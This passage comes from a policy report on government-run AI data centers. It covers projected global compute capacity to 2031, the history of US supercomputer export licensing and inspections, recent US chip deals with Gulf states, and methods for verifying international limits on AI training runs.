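He thinks a cheaper project that stayed a few months behind the frontier would not help much. If American models remain available, it is better to buy them. If they don't, being second is not good enough, and the follower can no longer learn by studying the leader's products. But these are not the only possibilities. Access could also become expensive or intermittent, and a slightly weaker domestic model would then be useful insurance.

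Leicht himself doubts that any of this will happen, because cautious governments would have to risk their finances on what they regard as speculation. Washington could also offer individual members better terms to get them to leave. EuroHPC has had trouble getting countries to commit €100 million per site, which supports his doubts.

If such a project went ahead, it would quickly change the estimates above. It would be too large to hide, and several governments would jointly own it, so each would have some reason to watch the others. But it would exist because its members no longer trusted the United States, which would make American inspections hard to negotiate.

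### Where the capacity could be in 2031

Europe 2031 expects the world's AI data centers to grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. Growth would slow over that period because factories can't make enough chips. The forecast gives these shares:

| Region | Share in 2031 | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Just under 70% | 255 GW |
| China | 15% | 55 GW |
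| Europe | 5% | 21 GW |
| Rest of the world | 11% | 40 GW |

Europe's share would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall again as other regions grew faster. In a more ambitious scenario, it would reach 15% in 2031, with most of the gain coming out of the United States' share.

Announced projects of at least a gigawatt total almost 24 GW across the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. These totals include private as well as state projects, so the 40 GW for the rest of the world is a generous upper limit on what those governments could control.

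The European forecast assumes that developers will build most of what they have announced, which is optimistic given the record of setbacks. If a quarter of the forecast 21 GW were never built, Europe would have about 16 GW. Measuring capacity by power also overstates China's share, because its chips use more electricity for the same work. When Europe 2031 made its forecast, China had about 11% of the world's capacity by power but only about 5% in H100-equivalents.

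The forecast suggests that state programs would not end the American lead by 2031, even if its estimates are far off. The US government would have direct legal authority over most of the world's AI compute, though it would have to choose to use it.

### A few large programs or many small ones

For frontier training, a few large programs matter much more than many small ones. The six-month run calculated earlier would take about 13 machines like JUPITER or 60 like Isambard-AI, all working on one model. Their operators would have to turn away other users and exchange huge amounts of data. Governments could do this in an emergency, but it would be hard to keep secret.

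Regulators who worry mainly about frontier models could therefore start with a short list of Stargate UAE, Humain and Solstice, and might later add South Korea and the largest gigafactories. The tender allows a gigafactory to span several countries but requires the operator to run it as one integrated system, so regulators should count it as one large site.

Small programs also pose other risks. Even a machine like Isambard-AI can train a model that passes the EU's reporting threshold, or run a downloaded or stolen one. There will also be many of these machines. Singapore, for example, has committed S$270 million to expanding its national supercomputing center and related training, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Inspecting every small public computer would take a lot of staff and probably turn up mostly weather models and student projects.

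The most useful figure for a regulator is the size of the largest group of connected chips that a single user can reserve. National totals are a poor guide to which programs need attention. India offers more chips than JUPITER has, but a single team could not easily use them all together, as it could in principle with JUPITER's.

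## Licensing and inspecting computers that states run

When a ministry runs its own data center, a foreign regulator has no cloud company to ask about it. Outsiders can inspect the center only if the state agrees, and the state has more reason to agree if it can't get the hardware any other way. Starting in the 1980s, the United States made this kind of bargain when it sold supercomputers to foreign governments, setting conditions on who could use them, for what purpose, and who could inspect them.

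### India's weather computer

In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2003), a report for the US Congress, describes this as the first multilateral attempt to limit the spread of weapons by controlling supercomputer exports. Because both governments applied similar rules, a buyer that disliked the US conditions would have had trouble getting better ones from Japan.

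India wanted at least two American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that negotiators had tentatively agreed on safeguards after a year of deadlock. India had asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24 but settled in October 1987 for the single-processor XMP-14. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that the machine cost $20 million and that the two governments had also signed guidelines for later sales. An Indian minister assured the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that the smaller machine had the same type of processor as the larger one and met India's needs.

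The Cray went to a weather forecasting center in New Delhi. It stayed under direct US security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*. Geospatial World describes a US-appointed gatekeeper who closely monitored visitors and what the computer processed. India's space agency needed 12 to 18 hours to process one radar image taken from an aircraft on its own computer, but the gatekeeper effectively ruled out using the Cray. The center also turned away engineers who wanted to do calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles, according to a 1993 article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021).

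This was much closer supervision than any customer check on a cloud company provides, and a government operator accepted it. It also seems to have kept weapons work off the machine. But India resented it, and a second sale failed. Cray had built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but US officials spent two years arguing over the safeguards, and India pulled out in December 1992.

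By then India had spent a similar sum on developing its own PARAM computers, which it could use in its nuclear program or sell abroad without anyone's permission. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against nuclear proliferation, told Auerbach that this vindicated the policy, because it had forced India to build its own computer. Cray's representative complained that the US government had created a competitor. Both had a point. The conditions worked on the computer India bought, but they gave US officials no control over the ones it built.

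### The standard terms

US officials later turned such conditions into a standard contract, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The buyer promises to use the computer only for approved activities and never for missiles or nuclear, chemical, or biological weapons. The buyer may not move the machine to another user, even within the country, and needs permission to upgrade it or combine it with other equipment. The buyer must also keep two years of usage logs and block unapproved remote access.

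US inspectors may visit at short notice. They can analyze the programs on the machine, compare the logs with the license and check every user. Officials could add or drop conditions depending on the risk. Most commercial buyers only had to sign a certificate.

These terms would close several of the gaps that state-run AI computers create. The ban on transfers would prohibit a science ministry from passing chips to the army, and two years of logs would normally reveal a large training run. In August 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still required a signed safeguard plan with license applications for supercomputers going to certain countries. Washington could therefore use an existing kind of agreement for AI chips, although it would have to rewrite the list of forbidden uses.

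### Fewer licenses and more checks

In October 1995 President Clinton announced that far fewer computers would need a license. The new 1996 rules sorted countries into four tiers and measured computer performance in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second).

| Tier | Examples | Rule in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canada, Western Europe, Japan | No license needed |
| 2 | South America, much of Southeast Asia, South Africa | License above 10,000 MTOPS |
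| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | License above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons users and above 7,000 for everyone else |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Officials normally refused |

Senator Thad Cochran said at a U.S. Senate hearing that the number of supercomputer licenses had fallen by almost 90%. For Tier 3 countries, much now depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military, which the seller had to judge.

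Sales to Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories soon showed how unreliable this was. Johnson (1997) described the case in *Export Controls*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In late 1995, two US manufacturers applied to sell computers to the laboratories, reportedly for monitoring pollution. The US government returned the applications without approving them because it wanted more information about the intended use. Press reports then revealed that Russia had obtained American computers anyway. Silicon Graphics had sold four to one laboratory for $650,000, and a European distributor had sold an IBM machine to Russia's atomic energy ministry for $7 million. The ministry had told one seller that it wanted to model water pollution, but its officials later said the computers would help maintain nuclear weapons.

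Another 16 IBM computers took a longer route to Russia and ended up at Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. According to a report summarized by the Jamestown Foundation, IBM built them in Germany, and they traveled by air to Amsterdam and then overland to Russia, supposedly for a software company. The United States demanded them back and negotiated with Russia, whereas a private smuggler would have faced prosecution. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that after two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the computers to a new commercial computing center in the same town.

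Congress reacted in 1997 by requiring sellers to give notice before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Four government departments then had ten days to object, and if any did, the seller needed a license. Officials also had to check each of these computers after delivery. To help them find the machines, the export control agency, then called the Bureau of Export Administration (1998), made sellers report the details within 30 days of shipping.

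GAO's *Export Controls* found that most of the first 938 proposed exports had gone ahead without a license. By October 1999 officials had a backlog of 286 exported computers to check, almost two-thirds of them in China, according to GAO's testimony that month. China had allowed no inspection visits until 1998. In January 2002 a US official said the backlog was about 700 computers, some too old to matter, and that China had denied access to advanced machines with possible military uses.

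The Clinton administration had argued that visiting every site would be ineffective and wasteful. That seems right, since inspectors who must visit every bank and oil company have less time for the few sites that worry them. In January 2004 the Government Accountability Office concluded in a wider audit that such checks gave only "limited assurance" of proper use.

### Why ordinary processors defeated the limits

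The system also weakened because ordinary computers became much faster. In 1992 the United States required a license for any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 2001 most new desktop computers were rated at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and machines that powerful had recently needed a license if they were going to a Russian weapons laboratory. Officials kept raising the limit, and in January 2001 it reached 85,000 MTOPS for Tier 3 countries, more than 400 times the 1992 figure.

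Buyers could also combine small computers into a large one. Twenty desktops rated at 5,000 MTOPS each have a combined rating of 100,000, above even the 2001 limit, though slow connections would reduce their useful speed. Johnson calculated that one Russian laboratory could join its new machines into a cluster of about 9,000 MTOPS, well above the limit for any Russian buyer at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security eventually called computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS "uncontrollable" because they were widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had disputed one part of this argument, that buyers could freely get such machines from foreign suppliers.

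AI chips are harder to replace with ordinary parts. Every large AI computer is already a cluster, so export rules apply to the chips themselves. The closest equivalent to the desktop processor of the 1990s is probably the gaming graphics card. Nvidia's RTX 4090, for example, has about a third of an H100's rated performance, but much less memory and no comparably fast link to other cards. A state could train a small model on thousands of them, but training a frontier model would be very difficult. Advanced AI chips also come mostly from one manufacturer, whereas desktop computers were mass-market products sold everywhere.

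The United States could still lose control of AI chips in other ways, such as growth in Chinese production, better algorithms and training across several sites. Ansari (2026) estimates in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments can use the concentration of chipmaking to impose new checks until some time between 2032 and 2036. Checks built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread. If chipmakers started now, these checks would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, which leaves little room for delay, although all these dates are rough.

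### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025, brought back country tiers for AI chips. It left the United States and 18 close allies largely unrestricted and kept the existing restrictions on countries such as China. Most other countries would each have been allocated about 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could have doubled its allocation by signing a security agreement with Washington.

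Approved data center operators could go beyond these allocations. American and allied companies could apply for "universal" status, which let them build in most countries if they put no more than 7% of their AI capacity in any one of them. A company from elsewhere could apply for "national" status and install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in a country by the end of 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required operators to have a track record of, or a credible plan for, maintaining physical, cyber and personnel security and respecting human rights.

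An ordinary allocation was about a sixth of what a state would need to finish one of the largest training runs of mid-2026 within six months, while a national operator at its limit would have had just enough. The rule therefore reserved frontier-scale computing for operators that had accepted American security conditions.

Nobody knows how well this would have worked, because the US government withdrew the rule two days before most of its requirements were due to apply on May 15, 2025. Nvidia and some friendly countries outside the top tier had opposed it. The wording on country allocations was still in the export regulations in August 2026, although officials had said they would not enforce it. The Future Society points out that the withdrawal left the US government free to decide access through separate licenses and deals with individual governments.

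### What the Gulf agreements disclose

The first big deals came within days, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of US technology. The two governments said they would jointly regulate access to the new Abu Dhabi campus, which they reserved for American hyperscalers and other approved cloud companies. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

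Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with the United States in November 2025. The Commerce Department then authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. By the conversion used earlier, that is about 80,000 H100s per company, or roughly twice Humain's known order. The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements and that it would monitor their compliance.

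These announcements leave out the details that matter most for oversight: who may enter a data center, how much notice inspectors must give, whether they may read usage logs, and what happens if the Saudi or Emirati government wants to train its own model. US authorities can demand records from an American company that runs the machines, as planned at Stargate UAE, but if G42 or Humain runs them, oversight depends on license conditions that the public has not seen. Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42 came with a binding agreement and assurances to the US and UAE governments, but Microsoft described the terms only in outline.

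Such secrecy is normal in export licensing. In 1997 Johnson told a congressional committee that the law prevented him from discussing the Russian license applications in public, and current law has a similar rule. The rule protects business secrets, but it also makes it hard for other governments to judge whether the Gulf states got easier terms than they would get. A government that suspects favoritism has less reason to accept inspectors itself.

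### What inspectors could check now

License conditions apply only to chips that the United States controls. Governments could instead agree to check one another's computers, whoever made the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how states could do this if some of them tried to cheat.

The simplest approach starts with each state declaring its AI data centers. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This requires access but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart would focus more on tracking chips from the factory than on searching for secret buildings, because a state could spread its chips over many small sites. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go further, calling for a global registry that would help governments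 halt all training above a set size. They acknowledge that the political will for this may not exist.

Satellites can help find large data centers that a state has not declared, because infrared cameras can detect their heat. Electricity use is a useful check on declared sites. The servers in Amazon's cluster of 20,000 H100s draw about 25 megawatts. If a state declared a similar cluster but its servers drew 125 megawatts, inspectors would have good reason to ask whether it held 100,000 chips. However, power readings can't show what the chips are calculating. A climate simulation can look much like AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection gives false alarms.

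| Check | What it shows | Usable now? | What the state must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits and chip counts | How many chips there are and where | Yes | Entry and cameras |
| Satellite and heat images | Some large undeclared sites | Yes, but it can miss sites | Nothing |
| Power use | Roughly how much hardware is running | Yes | Access to meter readings |
| Usage records | Which jobs were probably training runs | Yes, if the operator is honest | Access to records |
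| Re-running samples of past work | Whether the records are true | No, it needs a data center that both sides trust | Access to code and data |
| Chips that count their own calculations | Total compute used for training | No, it needs years of development | New or modified chips |

Software can already distinguish AI training from other computing jobs. Ansari cites tests in which it identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. No operator in those tests tried to disguise the work, but a state with something to hide would.

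Inspectors need a way to account for computing work they cannot identify. Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting method in which the operator declares how it used its chip-hours, inspectors verify as many of them as they can, and everyone then assesses whether the unverified hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

At the 40% utilization rate assumed throughout, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip hours in a year. To rule out a hidden run of that size, inspectors would have to account for at least this share of them:

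1 − 70/876 = 0.92

Inspectors could rule out a 10^26 FLOP run even if 8% of the site's work were unexplained. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the unexplained share would have to be below 0.8%, which is probably unrealistic. JUPITER has about 24,000 chips of this class, which provide 210 million chip hours in a year, so inspectors could rule out a 10^26 FLOP run there with a third of its work unexplained. This kind of accounting is thus easiest for small machines and high limits, and a state that uses several sites would have to let inspectors check the records of all of them together.

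Another option is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but they couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. This could suit many sovereign programs, since governments often say they mainly want to run models at home, but not a program that wanted to keep the option of training its own models.

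More ambitious methods build the checks into hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes neutral data centers that rival states would build and guard together, and tamper-detecting meters that inspectors could add to existing chips. It also reports that experts disagree widely about whether hardware checks could work between states. Optimists expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists consider it impossible.

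Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and found that those best suited to an international treaty were mostly the least ready, with physical inspection the main exception. Scher and Thiergart said that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research, but that better access could often make up for missing technology. Ansari's ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along. For now, an agreement would have to rely mainly on people visiting buildings and reading logs, as the agreement on India's Cray did.

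### How the number of states matters

Inspection between states becomes harder to organize as more states take part. Suppose every pair of states in a group negotiates its own arrangement for mutual inspection. In a group of *n* states, each has *n* − 1 partners. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of arrangements is:

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

A common inspectorate needs only one arrangement with each state.

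| States | Arrangements between pairs | Arrangements with a common inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |

If 20 states inspected one another under bilateral arrangements, each would have to host inspectors from the 19 others. Adding a 21st state would require 20 more arrangements, compared with one under a common inspectorate. Scher and Thiergart likewise think verification is easier when export controls keep AI chips in few countries, because fewer governments have to take part.

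The formula exaggerates the problem somewhat. Most pairs of states have little reason to inspect each other, and a few powerful states might do most of the inspecting. In a group of 20, the United States alone could inspect all the others that buy its chips. That would take only 19 arrangements, but it would leave American computers unchecked. The workload also depends more on the number of large sites than on the number of states. Twenty countries with one big data center each might be easier to inspect than two countries with fifty each.

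Nuclear safeguards already work through a common body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, visits sites, installs cameras, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. Chip counts, cameras and power readings are reasonable counterparts to some of these methods. But chips emit no radiation that a border guard could detect, and a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied.

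The nuclear inspection system also took decades to build, and it has had gaps. In the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while it ran a secret weapons program elsewhere, which led the International Atomic Energy Agency to seek wider powers in the 1990s. The five recognized nuclear weapon states choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors, and the states with the most AI computing power might demand the same privilege. Inspectors would then see Isambard-AI but perhaps not Solstice, which is far larger.

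### Whether more owners could help

Some people argue that oversight would improve if more states had computing power. The Future Society, a policy organization, collected their arguments in an August 2026 study of European data centers but did not endorse them. Several of the arguments depend on unsettled questions.

The legal argument for training more models in Europe is fairly strong. The EU's rules mostly apply when a developer puts a model on the European market, so a company that trains one for internal use may escape them. If more training took place in Europe, legislators could attach safety conditions to the data centers. This would help most when a private company does the training, because a government that trains its own model would be imposing the conditions on itself.

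Building and running data centers also creates expertise. A common inspectorate would need people who can notice problems in a usage log, and it could hardly recruit them all from the United States and China. Wider ownership might also let more independent teams spot a dangerous development and respond to it.

Neither benefit requires a huge computer. The Future Society describes secure facilities where auditors could examine a frontier model without the developer losing control of it, and estimates that tens to low hundreds of GPUs would be enough. Existing methods can confirm that an answer came from the model a company says it used, with about 1% more computing. A country could therefore gain much of the expertise from a machine far smaller than a gigafactory, although developers might be more willing to cooperate if they already kept their models in a large data center nearby.

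Countries with their own computing power would also have a stake in common rules, since they could demand as much openness from others as they offered. But a state that has spent billions on a frontier project has more to lose from a limit on training, and it may fear that rivals would cheat. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that governments may see checks as a threat to their security or as interference in domestic affairs. China gave US inspectors little access even when it was buying American computers, and India preferred a machine that needed no foreign approval once it could build one.

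Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the size of the program. A state with a modest public computer gains staff and experience and gives up little by admitting inspectors, while a state trying to match OpenAI or a rival power has secrets to protect and a reason to hurry. If so, ten more machines like Isambard-AI would worry regulators much less than one more secret frontier project, and might even help them.

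Britain now has a chance to test interest in common rules. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 has 19 member countries, plus the European Union and the African Union. If every pair of those countries inspected each other, they would need 171 arrangements, so any checks on computers would need a common body or would have to start with a much smaller group.

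Governments will probably find it easier to agree on independent checks for companies than for their own machines. Britain could make checks on state-run computers more credible by opening Isambard-AI to foreign inspectors before asking other governments to open theirs. The risk would be small because a university runs it and most of its work is civilian research. Inspectors could practice counting chips and reading logs in a state-funded data center, though they would not learn whether a defense ministry would ever let them in.
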